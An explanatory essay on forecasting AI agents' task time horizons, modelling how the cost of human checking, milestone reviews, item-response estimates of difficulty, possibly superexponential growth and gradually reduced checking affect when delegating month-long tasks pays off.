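| 50 percent horizon | Usable horizon, β = 1 | Usable horizon, β = 1.3 |
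|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60 hours | 15 hours |
| 100 hours | 500 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 127 hours |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 214 hours |

With a β of 1, the usable horizon is always five times the 50 percent horizon, so it grows as fast as METR's trend. With a β of 1.3, when the 50 percent horizon rises 83-fold, from 12 hours to 1,000, the usable horizon rises only about eightfold. The usable horizon can never exceed 214 hours, because checking a task of that length takes as long as doing it. This limit applies even to a perfect agent if people still check everything. With a β of 0.7, the usable horizon grows faster than the trend, and a 50 percent horizon of 100 hours would make tasks of around 20,000 hours worth trying. That is ten working years, far longer than any task on which anyone has tested the success curve.

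The next table shows how long the 50 percent horizon has to be before a user breaks even on a month-long task, and when it would reach that length. The dates start from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and assume it doubles every 3.6 months.

| β | Success rate needed | 50 percent horizon needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% | 5 hours | Already passed |
| 1 | 20% | 33 hours | Already passed |
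| 1.3 | 93% | 3,300 hours | August 2028 |

If β is 1, a month-long task may already be worth giving to an agent, well before agents have a 50 percent chance of completing one. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed about 23 percent of the time and save its user an average of four hours. If human judgment also shortens the horizon by a factor of seven, the break-even date moves to June 2027.

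With a β of 1.3, checking delays the forecast only modestly, to August 2028, but delegating a month-long task would save almost no time then or later. Checking the work takes 155 hours, so even an agent that always succeeds would save only 12 of the 167 hours. A 200-hour task would not be worth delegating until nine months later, when the 50 percent horizon reaches around 18,600 hours, and a 215-hour task would never be worth delegating.

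### What would count as a month-long task?

Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most months-long human tasks require collaboration. Critics and defenders of *AI 2027* can therefore agree on an agent's time horizon and still expect very different things from it. METR rates each task on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear goals. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of these signs, and no task has more than 8.

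Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes having no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, such as a budget. Lee adds that goals often change while people work on a project, and that sometimes it isn't clear at the start what needs doing. A benchmark task stays the same however long the agent takes.

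This makes a long horizon ambiguous. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no feedback at all. He says there is no right answer because METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

Suppose a manager spends half an hour a day with an employee, or about 10 hours a month. If the agent gets the same attention, the manager spends no extra time by using AI. If the agent works alone for the month, the manager saves the 10 hours but has to judge a month of decisions at the end without having seen any of them made.

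Hours are also hard to count when many people work on a task in parallel, a problem that someone in the AI Futures Project raises. If a task takes ten people a month, it could count as 167 hours, the time each person works, or 1,670, the total for the group. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this choice moves the forecast by a year.

### Reviews at milestones

Most managers would check an employee's month-long task as it progresses, looking at the plan, then an early version, then the later stages. People can check an agent's work the same way, and this can save them a lot of time.

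Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon is given a project that would take a person 167 hours. A reviewer can check the whole project at the end, a week's worth of work at a time, or a day's worth at a time. Whenever a piece fails, a person does it by hand before the agent continues. The table gives the average total human hours for the project.

| Size of each piece | Success rate per piece | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
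|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 23% | 136 h | 163 h | 284 h |
| A week (40 hours) | 50% | 95 h | 117 h | 185 h |
| A day (8 hours) | 80% | 51 h | 67 h | 96 h |

Smaller pieces work better in every column. With a β of 1.3, part of the benefit is less checking, since 21 daily checks take 62 hours in total and checking the whole month at once takes 155. With a β of 0.7, daily checks take longer in total, 18 hours instead of 7, but a failure wastes only a day's work instead of a month's. At that β, handing over the whole month at once beats weekly pieces only once the 50 percent horizon reaches about 8,500 hours, or more than four working years.

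The table overstates the benefit of checking small pieces because it assumes that splitting the project takes no extra work and that good pieces always fit together. If β is 1.3 because distant parts can conflict, checking each day's work separately misses the errors that made the longer check so slow. A reviewer who rereads all the earlier work at every milestone can spend more time than one who waits until the end. Milestones work best when the early ones settle decisions that later work depends on, such as which data to use. Luo and Ding's web page experiments also supported reviewing early.

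With daily reviews, the agent does 21 supervised one-day tasks instead of a month of autonomous work, and somebody has to be available for each task. A company could complete month-long projects this way long before any agent has a month-long horizon, so forecasts of the horizon may be a poor guide to when such projects become common. Even once its agents have month-long horizons, a company might still review their work every day because that costs less.

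### Is every doubling equally hard?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The two steps look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. Here the questions are METR's 228 tasks and the students are 26 AI models. The log-odds of success depend on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty.

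METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, their curve predicted successes better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

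This changes little about recent models. The corrections are largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1 already had a 40-minute horizon in December 2024, so the flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then, which happened above it.

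Forecasts of month-long tasks have to extrapolate, because METR's data stopped at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must follow the same line for longer tasks, and it could rise more steeply or flatten out again. If AI ability keeps improving at its current rate, the time horizon would take about nine months to go from 30 hours to 167 (about a month of work) if the line continues, 18 months if it becomes twice as steep, and four and a half months if it becomes half as steep.

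A month of routine programming may be little more than four separate weeks of work, which would make the curve flatter. The curve could be steeper for research, because a month of it can involve choices whose results take weeks to appear, and agents get little practice at those. METR's November suite has tasks long enough to start testing this, but the human times for many of the longest ones are estimated rather than measured, and errors in those estimates could make the curve look flatter or steeper than it is.

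### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Kwa thinks there is a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. People don't have a fixed limit on the length of projects they can carry out, so an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a fixed rate is always finite, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

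Error recovery is one way this can happen. In the earlier example of an agent that fixes its own mistakes, the 50 percent horizon is 23 hours when the agent repairs 70 percent of them, 34 hours at 80 percent, and 69 hours at 90 percent. At 100 percent, the horizon has no limit. Each 10-point increase in the repair rate lengthens the horizon by more than the one before.

AI can also speed up its own development. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains recursive self-improvement (RSI), the feedback loop that METR's report on Anthropic made many people worry about. If agents do more of the research, the next model arrives sooner, does even more of it, and speeds up the one after that. Kokotajlo argues that agents wouldn't need to handle very long tasks for this. Their horizons would only need to grow fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks they have to do next, though one of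 his colleagues admits to not fully understanding the argument.

Growth in time horizons has already sped up once, which could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single change caused by more reinforcement learning. The doubling time has barely changed since the end of 2025, so growth on METR's tasks doesn't seem to have sped up further in 2026. But measurement error at these task lengths is large enough to hide a moderate change.

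Faster growth would affect later dates most. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would still take about seven months to reach a working month. The horizon would become infinite after three years, in September 2029, whereas steady doubling would give about 41,000 hours by then.

This would not raise the 214-hour ceiling for a β of 1.3, because that ceiling comes from the people doing the checking. The feedback loop could also leave less time for other checks. Rodriguez points out that developers have less time with each round to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next.

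### Checking less as trust grows

The ceiling would rise if people checked less. Employers review a new hire's work closely and then relax as the person proves reliable, and users could do the same with agents. In the example with a β of 1.3, if checking a one-hour task takes six minutes instead of 12, the ceiling rises tenfold, from 214 hours to about 2,150. The 50 percent horizon needed to break even on a month-long task falls from 3,300 hours to about 140. On the current trend, agents would reach that horizon 16 months sooner, in the spring of 2027 instead of August 2028. A forecast that checking will prevent month-long delegation therefore depends on checks staying almost as thorough as they are now.

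Agents have one advantage over new employees in building trust. An employee completes perhaps a dozen month-long projects in a year, while thousands of users can give the same model similar projects at once and pool the results. Users could then learn from the pooled failures which kinds of task need a close look.

But users would have to build that record by checking. If the results of 30 month-long tasks have no faults, users can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of such results are faulty. If β is 1 and checking a one-hour task takes 12 minutes, those 30 checks take 1,000 hours, or six months of one person's time. Records for short tasks take much less time to build, but they don't show whether the agent can be trusted with long ones.

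The record may also become outdated quickly, because a new model can fail in new ways. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Newer models are usually better, so users might reasonably carry over some of their trust, but they can't know how much without checking again.

No one seems to have published measurements of how much less people check an agent's work as it proves reliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

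Some users might skip the check once an agent succeeds 98 percent of the time, the level that Kwa says some critical tasks require. On the success curve assumed here, the 98 percent horizon is about 92 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. To do a month of unchecked work at that standard, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 15,300 hours. On the current trend, agents reach that in April 2029, two years after they reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks. METR cannot measure success rates as high as 98 percent on tasks that long, so the first people to rely on such an agent would also be the first to test whether the curve is right.
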